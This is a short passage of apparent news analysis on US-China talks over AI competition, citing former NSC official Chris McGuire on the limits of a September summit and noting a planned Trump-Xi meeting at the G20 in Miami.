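Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. The United States is ahead, he told a panel quoted by VOA, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees value in talks that help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence in each other. In Osgood's view, restraint between rivals would have to start this way, but his method also requires one side to make the first concession. By early December, neither government had offered to limit its developers. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.
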